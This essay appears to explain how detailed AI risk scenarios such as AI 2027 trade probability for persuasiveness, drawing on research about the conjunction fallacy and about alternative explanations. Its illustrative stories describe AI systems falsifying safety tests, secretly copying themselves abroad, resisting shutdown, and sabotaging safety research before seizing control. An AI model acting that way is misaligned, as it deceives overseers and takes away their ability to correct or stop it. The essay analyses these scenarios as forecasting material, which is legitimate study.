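# Using several alternative scenarios to communicate AI risk

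## Why adding detail makes a story more convincing and less probable

People who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence often tell a story that starts on a particular date and follows what a company builds and what a government decides until disaster strikes. Forecasters call this kind of step-by-step account of one possible future a scenario. The best-known scenario about AI is *AI 2027*, which a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It begins in mid-2025, covers several months at a time until 2027, and then goes month by month. In one of its two endings, almost everyone dies in 2030.

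Writers present AI risk as a story because a story is easier to grasp than an abstract argument. But every added detail is one more thing that has to come true. The conjunction problem is that detail makes a risk story more convincing to some readers, but also less probable and easier for critics to dismiss. Communicators have tried four remedies: writing more than one ending, publishing a set of different scenarios, telling readers that the story is one of many, and arguing that many paths lead to the same outcome. A short invented story can show the arithmetic that all four have to deal with.

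### A story in seven details

> In 2031 a large AI company hands most of its research over to an AI system. Training has unintentionally given the system the goal of keeping its experiments running, whatever the consequences. The system falsifies the results of its safety tests. The company's board, afraid of a rival, releases it anyway. The government hires the system to run the national electricity grid. The system secretly copies itself to data centres abroad. Operators try to switch it off but fail, and they never regain control.

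Suppose each sentence of the story is one detail, and a reader gives each detail a probability of 70%, assuming all the earlier ones have happened. The first two details together then have a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The probability falls to 34% for three details, 24% for four, 17% for five, 12% for six and about 8% for all seven. The reader considers each step more likely than not once the earlier ones have happened, but should still put the odds against the whole story at about eleven to one.

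The 8% belongs to this exact story, with its date, its electricity grid and its copies abroad. What worries the writer is a kind of outcome: people permanently lose control of an AI system they depend on. That could also happen in 2034, or in a hospital network, or without any falsified tests. So the probability of the outcome has two parts:

P(outcome) = P(exact story) + P(outcome comes about in some other way)

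The seven steps determine the probability of the exact story, but not the probability that people lose control if events depart from it. Two readers could both put the exact story at 8% and still differ by a factor of six on the total risk. If one thinks people would still lose control in half of the remaining futures, her total is 8% plus half of 92%, or 54%. If the other thinks the chance in those futures is only 1%, his total is about 9%.

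A low probability for the exact story therefore gives little more than a minimum for the total risk. It would be more informative if some step in the story were unavoidable. For example, if people could lose control only after a company had handed its research to an AI system, the risk of losing control could be no higher than the probability of that handover.

A reader named Richard drew the same distinction in a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's LessWrong essay *Burdensome Details* (2007). Richard wrote that people who present detailed futures usually mean that "something like this will happen". His example was *Frankenstein*, which has almost no chance of coming true as written but still conveys a general point about reckless experiments. He also noted that some readers will mistake the fictional details for the claim.

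### The conjunction rule and the conjunction fallacy

By the conjunction rule, the probability that several things all happen cannot exceed the probability of any one of them, so P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Every future in which A and B both happen is also one in which B happens, so the combination cannot be more probable than B. The rule holds whether or not A and B influence each other.

People often judge a detailed combination of events more probable than one of its parts, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Their most famous problem describes Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the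 feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option.

Their forecasting experiments come closer to AI risk stories because they deal with future causes and effects. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. That July, they put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged an outcome alone, while another judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. The figures are geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high estimates than ordinary averages.

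| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

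In each row, the event on the right is one way the event on the left can happen, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the forecasters rated the Polish scenario more than three times as likely as the diplomatic break alone. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people naturally asking how likely the effect is once the cause has occurred. A break in relations is quite likely after an invasion, and that high probability raises people's estimate that both will happen.

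Two of their other problems show how much the causal link matters. In one, 115 students read about a Mr. F., chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. In the other, the researchers gave the age to a second, unrelated man, and the error rate fell to 29%.

In the other problem, about a suspect named Mr. P, some students ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee, and others ranked the possibility that he had done so to stop the employee talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second, even though the version with the motive excludes killings for any other reason. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely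 in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted. The unintended goal in the invented AI story could easily meet all three conditions.

A detail can persuade without being especially probable. The review chapter *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* describes an experiment in which participants were told that O. has a degree in violin performance. They then chose the most probable of three statements: O. is an expert mountaineer, O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. Nearly everyone owns an umbrella, so adding that detail barely lowers the probability. Yet 83% of those who chose wrongly picked the music lessons. They were drawn to the detail that fit what they already knew about O., and good storytellers choose such details on purpose.

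The forecasters may have been more rational than the results suggest. Each saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. In another comment below Yudkowsky's essay, Nick Tarleton pointed out that the group who read about Poland may have learned something. If an invasion was a reasonably likely cause of a diplomatic break, and nobody would have thought of it unprompted, then that group could rationally give a higher figure than the other.

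A commenter called Hastings gave a sharper example using a very long number. Few people can tell whether such a number has a factor beginning with the digit 2, but if someone shows them a particular factor, they can check it by division in seconds.

Readers of an AI scenario may be in the same position, and a story that shows them a path they had overlooked gives them a good reason to raise their estimate. But under the conjunction rule, someone who now gives the story a probability of 8% must also give the outcome, by whatever path, a probability of at least 8%.

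### Whether readers break the rule or answer another question

Some psychologists deny that the people who judged Linda made a mistake. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that "probable" has several everyday meanings, among them "plausible" and "conceivable". Listeners expect a speaker to be relevant. Linda's biography is useless for comparing a group with its own subgroup, so people look for a meaning of "probable" that makes it relevant.

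In the first test of this, 18 students in Munich solved the problem and then explained the word "probability" to an imaginary foreigner. Fifteen of them violated the conjunction rule, and only 7 of the 39 explanations (18%) were mathematical. A second study gave the biography a use by asking how typical Linda was of each group before asking about probability. Violations fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud. In a third study, 20 students estimated how many of 200 women fitted each description, and none violated the rule.

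Tversky and Kahneman had foreseen some of this. They suspected that people might read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", so they tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% of answers still contained the error. When they offered a hypothetical $10 bet, which avoids the word "probable", the figure was 56%. In a medical version, they asked 62 physicians whether they had assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said no. They had also already found that asking for counts reduces the error. In the health survey problem, 65% of students made the error when asked for percentages of men, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men.

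The two camps later ran joint tests in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on the experiments beforehand and an arbiter helps run them (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*). One question was whether people read "bank tellers and feminists" as including women who are only one of the two. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated that work with 1,032 participants in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). They found the effect again for Linda, with no support for the ambiguity explanation. They found no effect for a second character, James. The entry on the 2001 paper in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the result as mixed.

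The early experiments probably overstated how common the error is. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* reaches that view after reviewing the controls for each misreading, but it also concludes that a well-chosen, carefully worded problem can still produce the error in more than half of judgments. Researchers design these problems to provoke the error, so that figure doesn't show how often people make it in ordinary reading.

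For a writer on AI risk, it matters less who is right. A reader who takes "how probable?" to mean "how plausible?" has made no logical error, but she still gives the longer story a higher number. The counting results suggest that writers could try asking readers in how many of 100 possible futures the story happens, and in how many the outcome happens, though this extrapolates from questions about bank tellers and heart attacks.

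### How the problem pulls two ways

A trusting reader overestimates the story's probability. According to Yudkowsky, readers average the claims, so a plausible claim makes up for an implausible one and the whole story feels about as likely as its typical part. On that account, someone who reads the invented story, with its seven steps at 70% each, feels that it is roughly 70% likely, when the probability of all seven together is 8%. He recommends adding up improbabilities instead, measured in bits, where each bit halves the probability. Each 70% step adds about half a bit, and all seven add up to 3.6 bits.

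His practical advice is to take the story apart and ask how the author could know each detail. If a futurist describes an arms race that begins when China rejects a treaty, the reader should ask why it has to be China. Evidence for one claim does not support the others, even if a single story presents them all.

Suppose a hostile reader grants each of the seven steps only a 50% chance. The product is below 1%, and she concludes that the danger is negligible. Her calculation is correct for the exact story, but as an estimate of the danger it omits every other way of losing control. The two readers who differed by a factor of six disagreed only about those other ways. More detail gives her more factors to multiply, so the same details that persuade a trusting reader also make her case look stronger.

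### Detail and plausibility in *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that his team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. A vague forecast is more likely to be true, he said, but a specific one gives other people something to argue with and build on.

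Tversky and Kahneman had used inflation forecasts to describe the same trade-off. A forecast of 6% to 9% may be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. They suggested valuing a message by how much people would learn from it if it were true, weighted by the chance that it is true.

Lifland's team tried to write what they thought most likely on the large points: timing, whether the AI systems would turn against their makers' intentions, and how far the government would step in. They then filled in smaller details that they knew were improbable. The clearest example is the AI systems' goals. In the story, the systems come to value power, resources and other things useful for almost any purpose for their own sake. Lifland, speaking from memory, put the probability of this at maybe 10% or 20%. The plot needed a specific goal, and any other would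 have been unlikely too.

He defended the technical particulars, such as which safety methods the fictional company tries and when, as an "existence proof" of one way things could plausibly go, and the authors are willing to argue for that much. Tversky and Kahneman accepted a similar use of scenarios. They thought scenarios were good for stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible, but highly misleading as the main tool for judging its probability.

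The distinction between an exact story and a kind of outcome applies even to the catastrophe. In the darker ending, the AI systems kill people with a biological weapon. Lifland thinks disaster is overdetermined once everyone defers to AI systems with the wrong goals, meaning that more than one route would be enough to cause it. But he puts the chance that such systems would kill all humans below 50%. A critic who finds the weapon far-fetched is objecting only to the last scene, which leaves the claim about losing control unanswered.

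Detail also makes a story hard to revise. The scenario puts a single American company, OpenBrain, well ahead of its rivals, which seemed a natural assumption when the team began writing in early 2024. By publication the race looked closer, but the team left OpenBrain in front because changing this would have required changes throughout the plot.

### Surprises, and the likeliest date

Lifland pointed out that an author who writes a scenario by asking, month after month, what is most likely to happen next can leave out events that are likely overall. Suppose a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. In every month it most likely doesn't happen, so the author never includes it. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the event has about a 63% chance of happening at least once (1 − 0.97³³), if the months are independent.

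Including a surprise event makes a scenario less probable because the author has to choose a month for it. If the event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a 33-month scenario in which it happens only in month 14 has a probability of 0.03 × 0.97³², or about 1.1%. The scenario without the event is about 32 times more likely, even though the event is more likely than not to happen at least once. With five independent kinds of surprise, each with a 3% chance per month, the chance that none happens falls below 1%, but the scenario with no surprises is still the most likely single path.

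Lifland thought his team had probably included too few wild events, but he also saw that each one gives critics "more ammo", since that exact event is very unlikely to happen.

Something similar happens with dates. A modal forecast gives the single most likely date for an event. A median forecast gives the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. They coincide when the possibilities spread evenly on both sides of the peak. Forecasts of new technology seldom look like that, because the event cannot come earlier than today and delays can run on for decades. Here is an invented forecast with that lopsided shape:

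| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 | 8% | 63% |
| 2032 | 7% | 70% |
| Later, or never | 30% | |

The modal (most likely) year is 2028 and the median is 2030. If an author sets the story in 2028, her own figures still imply a 70% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of that year.

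*AI 2027* has a title of this kind. When the writing began, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast close to 2027 for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do all the intellectual work people do). By publication his median had moved to 2028, though the team still considered 2027 the most likely year or close to it. In the August 2026 interview, Lifland said that Kokotajlo's latest median was 2030 and his most likely year was about 2028 or 2029, but that recent progress might have moved both earlier. Lifland thought Kokotajlo still gave a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence arriving by the end of 2027.

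## How imagining one outcome, or several, changes judged likelihood

Explanation bias is the rise in an outcome's judged likelihood after a person imagines or explains how it could happen. It occurs even when the person knows that the outcome is hypothetical. A person who reads a story about an AI disaster pictures one outcome. The psychological evidence for offering a second story comes from experiments in which people explained one outcome and then a different one. Their estimates afterwards were much the same as those of people who had explained nothing.

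### Imagining a single outcome

Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz first demonstrated the bias in 1977, in an experiment described in *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995). Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and wrote explanations of why a particular event might have happened later in a patient's life, such as suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps, an American volunteer programme. Although participants knew the events were hypothetical, those who had explained an event thought it more likely to happen.

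Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, reported two experiments about upcoming events. Before the American presidential election between Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine one of the two men winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. He then asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted.

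In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined. Imagining the event changed how likely students judged it to be, whether or not they also explained it. This makes his result the most relevant of the early ones to published scenarios, because readers imagine the events without writing explanations of them.

The effect can also last. Hirt and Markman cite a 1983 study by Craig Anderson in which people who explained why a theory might be true remained more confident in it a week later.

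### Why imagining raises the estimate

Carroll attributed his results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely when examples of it come to mind easily. Someone who has just pictured Carter winning can easily think of reasons why he would. Reasons for a Ford victory are no easier to recall than before, so a Carter victory seems more likely.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments and proposed a somewhat different mechanism. The task singles out one possibility, the focal hypothesis, and people temporarily assume it is true. While they do, they judge how well it explains the evidence, and they interpret that evidence and look for more with the hypothesis in mind. By the time they give a probability, the hypothesis looks well supported and they have hardly considered its rivals. On this view, any task that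 makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it.

Reading a scenario seems to be such a task. A reader who has accepted the first six steps of the invented story about the electricity grid for the sake of the plot will find the seventh fairly likely, and has little reason to doubt the earlier ones while reading. Tversky and Kahneman explained the high ratings for their Polish scenario in much the same way.

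On both accounts, the bias arises because people neglect alternatives, so having them explain another outcome as well should reduce it. By the mid-1980s several researchers had tried this with the opposite outcome and found that it did. Hirt and Markman cite a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which warning participants about possible bias and telling them to be unbiased had no effect, but telling them to consider the opposite worked. A stronger motive to be unbiased may be more effective than simply being told to be. In a 1995 experiment by Schuette and Fazio, people who expected to justify their judgments to others, and to have them compared with an expert panel's, showed no bias in how they weighed evidence.

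### What a second explanation might do

None of this explained why a second explanation helps, so Hirt and Markman tested three possibilities. People with reasons for two outcomes in mind might settle halfway between them. They might become confused and choose the middle of the scale simply because they are unsure. Or, having explained two outcomes, they might notice that the event is harder to predict than it seemed and start imagining other outcomes that nobody has mentioned.

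It matters a lot to a scenario writer which of these is right. If readers settle midway between the two endings, the writer's choice of endings determines their judgment, and a more extreme second ending shifts it further. If readers are only confused, they have learned nothing from the second story. But if they run further mental simulations, two stories can get them thinking about futures that neither one describes.

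When an event has only two possible outcomes, all three accounts predict an answer near the middle, so Hirt and Markman chose events with more than two.

### Firefighters and football teams

In the first study, 307 students at Indiana University considered whether people who take risks make better firefighters. Everyone read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the descriptions supported no conclusion either way. Some students explained why risk-taking might go with success, some why it might go with failure, and some why it might make no difference. Six other groups explained one of these possibilities and then another. A control group did mathematics problems instead.

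All of them then rated the true relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), where 7 meant no relationship. The control group averaged 8.2. Students who had explained only a positive relationship averaged 10.1, and those who had explained only a negative one averaged 5.9. The group that had explained why risk-taking might not matter averaged 8.1, almost the same as the control group.

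The next table compares the ratings after two explanations with the average of the two matching single-explanation groups, which is what splitting the difference would have produced. Each pair has two actual ratings, one for each order in which students gave the explanations.

| Relationships explained | Expected from splitting the difference | Actual average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Negative and none | 7.0 | 8.2 and 8.5 |
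| Positive and negative | 8.0 | 8.7 and 8.9 |
| Positive and none | 9.1 | 8.4 and 8.6 |

The actual ratings did not differ significantly from one another or from the control group's, so the students had not compromised between their explanations. They had not moved to the middle of the scale either, since all six averages were significantly above 7. They were as confident as everyone else, and 27% of them hedged when they gave their reasons, compared with 23% of those with one explanation. Their written reasons mentioned an average of 1.58 possible relationships, compared with 1.29 after a single explanation, and they were as likely to mention relationships they had not explained as those they had.

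Writing a second explanation removed the influence of the first, but it did not make the students accurate. Students who wrote both explanations returned to what the control group believed, and that group estimated a correlation of 0.32 even though the files contained no relationship.

The bias may not always disappear so completely. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) summarises a 1982 experiment in which Anderson used the same firefighter task. Explaining the opposite relationship reduced the bias, but people still leaned towards the relationship they had explained first. Describing both relationships before seeing any files worked equally well.

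In their second study, Hirt and Markman had 548 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison forecast a game between two fictional high-school football teams, Norwood and Medway. The students explained a close or a convincing win by one side, and most then explained a second result. In some groups, the second result had the same winner as the first. The students also listed every fact they could remember about the teams, so the researchers could check whether the forecasts simply followed what the students remembered.

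In the groups that explained two wins by the same team, memories and forecasts did not shift together. Students who explained both a close and a convincing Medway win remembered more facts favouring Medway. Of the remembered facts that favoured either team, 69% favoured Medway, compared with 62% in the control group. But their forecasts did not differ significantly from the control group's. This counts against the simplest availability account, in which people judge by whatever facts come to mind.

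Hirt and Markman conclude that even a second version of the same outcome removes the bias. Their figures support this better for one team than for the other. They combined the forecasts into a single scale, with higher scores favouring Medway, and the control group scored −0.17.

| Team that won in the explanations | Close win only | Convincing win only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwood | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.01 |
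| Medway | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

For Norwood, people who explained both wins favoured the team less than people who explained either one alone. For Medway, people who explained both favoured the team about as much as those who explained only the close win, so adding the close win may only have weakened the effect of explaining the convincing one. It would be rash to infer that two versions of one AI disaster would offset each other's effect on judged likelihood as well as a disaster and a different outcome would.

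### The alternative has to be plausible

The third study used a real contest. In May and June 1993, Hirt and Markman recruited 115 people who knew baseball well and gave them reports on the seven teams in the eastern division of the National League. Everyone outside the control group imagined that the Montreal Expos had won the division and explained how. Most then did the same for a second team, which was the St. Louis Cardinals, the Chicago Cubs or the Florida Marlins. The Cardinals and Cubs were fairly plausible winners. The Marlins were in their first season, and the control group ranked them well below every other team.

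| Winner or winners explained | Average chance given to the Expos | Average rank given to the Phillies (1 = first) |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 46% | 2.6 |
| Expos | 69% | 3.2 |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then a team of the participant's choice | 45% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% | 3.3 |

Explaining how the Expos might win raised their average judged chance from 46% to 69% and lowered the other six teams' combined chance from 54% to 31%. Also explaining how a plausible second team might win removed most or all of the increase. When the second team was the Marlins, a less plausible winner, participants still gave the Expos a 64% chance, which is not significantly different from 69%. They were also about as confident in their forecast as participants who had explained only an Expos win. Individual participants gave the Expos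 a higher chance the less plausible they found the second team (a correlation of 0.43).

The best evidence that people ran further simulations comes from their rankings of the Philadelphia Phillies, who were leading the division at the time and went on to win. The Cardinals and Cubs groups did not have to explain a Phillies win, but they ranked the Phillies higher than the Expos-only group did. They did not significantly raise their ranking of the team they had explained. Working out one plausible alternative seems to have reminded them of a better one.

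Each of the six groups had only about 19 people. However, Litchfield and Fan report that Hirt and colleagues replicated the plausibility effect in 2004, again with sports predictions.

The Marlins result suggests that adding a hopeful ending to an AI disaster story for balance may not lower readers' estimate of the disaster's likelihood if they find the rescue absurd. A believable second story should lower it, which a campaigner may not want.

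Lowering the estimate is not always a correction, either. The baseball fans had the same reports whether or not they had explained anything, so the extra 23 points reflected no new information. But an AI scenario may show a reader a danger she had overlooked. If she then returns to her original estimate after reading a second story, she is disregarding something she learned from the first.

### When two explanations feel like enough

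The possible futures of AI can't all be listed in advance, unlike the seven possible winners of a baseball division. Litchfield and Fan studied the effect of a second explanation in a similarly open-ended problem. Participants read about Mary, a district manager at a burger chain, who complains that her employees are lazy and steal food. They had to work out what was going wrong, and could then list any questions they wanted to ask.

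One group gave a single explanation. A second, the sequential group, gave an explanation, then imagined that it was wrong and gave another. A third, the simultaneous group, was told from the start to develop two good explanations, an approach borrowed from scenario planning, in which managers prepare for several futures at once. In the first experiment, 204 psychology students received a short description of the problem. In the second, 219 business students received the description along with a meal policy, an accounting statement and a plan of the restaurant.

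In both experiments, people who wrote two explanations were less willing to act before finding out more. Those in the simultaneous group were more confident in their second explanation than those in the sequential group, and no less confident in their first.

The effects on curiosity were less consistent. With the short description, people who wrote two explanations wanted to ask about a wider range of things. With the longer one, they did not, because two effects nearly cancelled out. People with more detailed second explanations asked broader questions (a standardised effect of 0.15), but writing two explanations otherwise narrowed the range (−0.16). Litchfield and Fan suggest that people who have several good explanations feel they need no more data, though they inferred this from a statistical model rather than asking participants. Still, a reader who finishes four well-made AI scenarios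 could easily come away thinking that the future must be one of the four.

Neither way of asking for two explanations reduced people's confidence in their first one, which is another difference from the baseball study. Litchfield and Fan add that Hirt and colleagues had found no reduction in 2004 either. In the burger case, confidence may not have fallen because both explanations could be true. Only one team can win a division, but employees can steal both because the managers are careless and because the chain hires badly. Two AI stories may be compatible in the same way if they describe different weaknesses that could exist together, and a second story then gives readers no reason to doubt the first.

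### When alternatives are hard to think of

Asking people to think of many alternatives themselves can increase bias rather than reduce it. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. Participants listed either two or ten thoughts about how an event might have turned out otherwise. Those who listed ten found the task hard, and their hindsight bias grew, presumably because they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few other ways for things to go. Those who listed two found the task easy and showed no significant hindsight bias.

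Sanna and Schwarz tested that explanation in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, using a college football game and the 2000 American presidential election. Participants who listed twelve ways things might have gone differently showed more hindsight bias than those who listed four. This increase depended on how people interpreted the difficulty of listing so many. When they attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, the increase disappeared, and the trend ran the other way.

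Purely physical effort had the same effect in *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*. Participants who contracted their brow muscles while considering alternatives rated the known outcome as more likely than participants with relaxed brows did.

All three papers deal with past events, so applying their findings to forecasts takes some caution. But if the organisers of a workshop on AI futures ask for ten ways a disaster could have been avoided, and participants can think of only four, participants may leave more convinced that it was unavoidable. Asking for two or three would be safer, as would telling participants beforehand that people find such lists hard because the subject is unfamiliar. A published set of scenarios avoids this particular problem because readers don't have to think of the alternatives themselves.

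### Readers receive explanations that someone else wrote

The main obstacle to applying this research is that most of the participants wrote their own explanations, whereas readers of a published scenario receive a finished one. To explain how the Cardinals could win, a baseball fan had to set aside his case for the Expos and go through the reports again, but a reader can enjoy the second ending of an AI story without reconsidering the first.

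Merely reading a statement can change what people believe. In *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, Mikell and Powell (2022) showed people false statements about history in a quiz, after warning them that some statements would be untrue. One was that the Tour de France had taken place every year since 1903. People who had seen such a statement later gave more credence to what it implied, in this example that the race was held during both world wars. The effect was small in the first experiment, which had 378 participants across all conditions, and about twice as large in the second. But the statements were single sentences about the past, and Mikell and Powell did not test whether a second, conflicting account would undo the effect.

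In *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, Koehler and Harvey (1997) asked people to identify 60 countries from an outline and a few clues, and to say how likely each answer was to be right. Other people then judged the same answers without having produced them. The answers were right 32% of the time. On average, the people who had produced them gave them a 38% chance of being right, and those who only judged them gave them 50%.

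Koehler and Harvey had expected this. Someone who has to come up with an answer usually considers several, and remembering the rejected ones gives them reasons to doubt the one they chose. Someone who is given the answer sees only that one. Writers and readers of AI scenarios are in similar positions. Eli Lifland knows which other goals his team could have given the AI systems in *AI 2027*, whereas readers see only the goals the team chose.

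A third group had to write down another country that might be correct before judging each answer, but this did not help, and they gave the original answers a 52% chance. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The task also differed from the one in the baseball study, where fans had to explain how an alternative could come about instead of only naming it. Naming another possibility may do far less than explaining how it could happen, and reading two full scenarios is somewhere in between.

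The gap between producers and recipients varied between experiments. It shrank considerably when the answers were dates, and it reversed in a task where people tried to keep a quantity within a target range. It had also reversed in an earlier experiment by Koehler, where the people who chose an answer were more confident than the recipients when both could see the complete list of possible answers. Koehler's result gives some support to showing readers the alternatives the writers considered, although few writers on AI could make such a list complete.

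Whether readers form their own view before or after reading a scenario may also affect how likely they think it is. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, asked students to estimate the years of historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. Some made their own estimate before seeing another student's, and others made it afterwards. Both groups had the same information by the end, yet those who saw the other student's estimate first had more confidence in it. Seeing that estimate had pulled their own closer to it, and they took the resulting agreement as confirmation. A scenario writer could guard against this by asking readers to write down their own forecast before reading.

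## Stories with branching endings

A branching story gives readers a second outcome to consider, so they don't have to think of one themselves. The writer tells one story, the shared trunk, up to some event and then continues it to two or more conclusions, the branching endings. *AI 2027* has this form.

### One story until October 2027

The shared part of the story runs from mid-2025 to October 2027. The fictional American company OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, and each one does more of the research that leads to the next. Early in 2027 China steals one of them, which keeps the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, close behind. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and is secretly working towards goals of its own. The company's safety researchers notice signs that it is sabotaging their work and circulate a memo. In October someone leaks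 the memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

The story branches when this committee decides what to do about Agent-4. The safety researchers want OpenBrain to stop using it. Their opponents call the evidence inconclusive and point out that DeepCent is only two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Officials and executives come to trust Agent-5 and give it more and more control, until humans can no longer stop it. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and uses its lead of a few months to develop a safer way of building AI, which turns out to work.

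The endings are more alike than their outcomes suggest. In both, the United States and China eventually make a deal over AI, and the Chinese systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend. The main difference is that in the slowdown ending the American systems do what their makers wanted.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that they wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They were not aiming for any particular ending. They finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending as a new branch because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from "roughly the same premises".

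This order affects how much weight each ending deserves as a forecast. The authors wrote the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and the slowdown ending by asking how things might still go well. A reader who sees only the finished endings could easily take them for the same kind of forecast.

### Why the authors wrote a second ending

On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan asked Lifland why a forecast needed a second ending when its authors thought the race ending was more likely. Lifland, reconstructing the reasons from memory, said the team wanted to know what success would look like and which decisions separated it from disaster. They also learned from trying to write an ending in which humanity would survive even if two or three months were too short to make AI safe. They couldn't write one that seemed realistic, because it needed governments to cooperate in ways they found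 hard to believe.

His last reason was that the team worried a single ending would make them seem more confident in it than they were. Two endings would show readers that the team considered both outcomes plausible, and would appeal to a wider audience.

A second ending shows readers that the authors are unsure what happens after the committee meets, but not how unsure they are about the preceding two and a half years, which have only one version.

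### What a fork does to the probabilities

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that events follow the trunk as far as the committee's decision. If they do, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the committee carries on and a 40% chance that it slows down. The race ending then has a 3% chance and the slowdown ending 2%, which add up to the trunk's 5%. In the other 95% of futures, events leave the trunk before the committee votes, and neither ending applies.

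Writing more endings would not change this. A third or a tenth could only take a share of the same 5%:

P(ending 1) + P(ending 2) + … ≤ P(trunk)

The race ending alone covers 3% of futures. Adding the second ending raises that to 5%, because the story then allows for both results of the vote. If a step has probability *p*, following both of its results multiplies the share of futures covered by 1/*p*, so a fork adds most where the writer is least sure. A fork at a step with a 50% chance doubles the coverage, but one at a step with a 90% chance increases it by only a ninth. A close vote was a sensible place to fork *AI 2027* by this measure. But a fork removes only its own step from the calculation, so a story that forks late still depends on every step before the fork.

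Even the 5% is a maximum. The committee must either keep using Agent-4 or stop, but each ending then adds years of further events. A future could match the story through the committee's vote and diverge from it a week later.

The events a trunk leaves out can be as much of a problem as the events it includes. Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, a writer called Yitzi published an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the most dramatic AI progress into the next decade. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project agreed that this could happen and supposed, for illustration, that each such shock had a 30% chance. Lifland described the same difficulty with surprise events.

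If the shocks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7³, or 34%. A trunk without them can therefore be at most 34% likely, and the events it does contain lower that further. The same limit applies to both endings. On the same figures, Yitzi's version, in which all three shocks happen, has a chance of 0.3³, or 2.7%.

### Forks placed early and late

Moving the fork earlier does not in itself help, even though fewer events then come before it. The gain comes from covering both outcomes of one detail. The invented story about the electricity grid has seven details with a 70% chance each, so the whole story has a chance of 8%. Suppose the writer adds a fork at the last detail, so that the operators fail to switch the system off in one ending and succeed in the other. The two endings together have a chance of 0.7⁶, or 12%.

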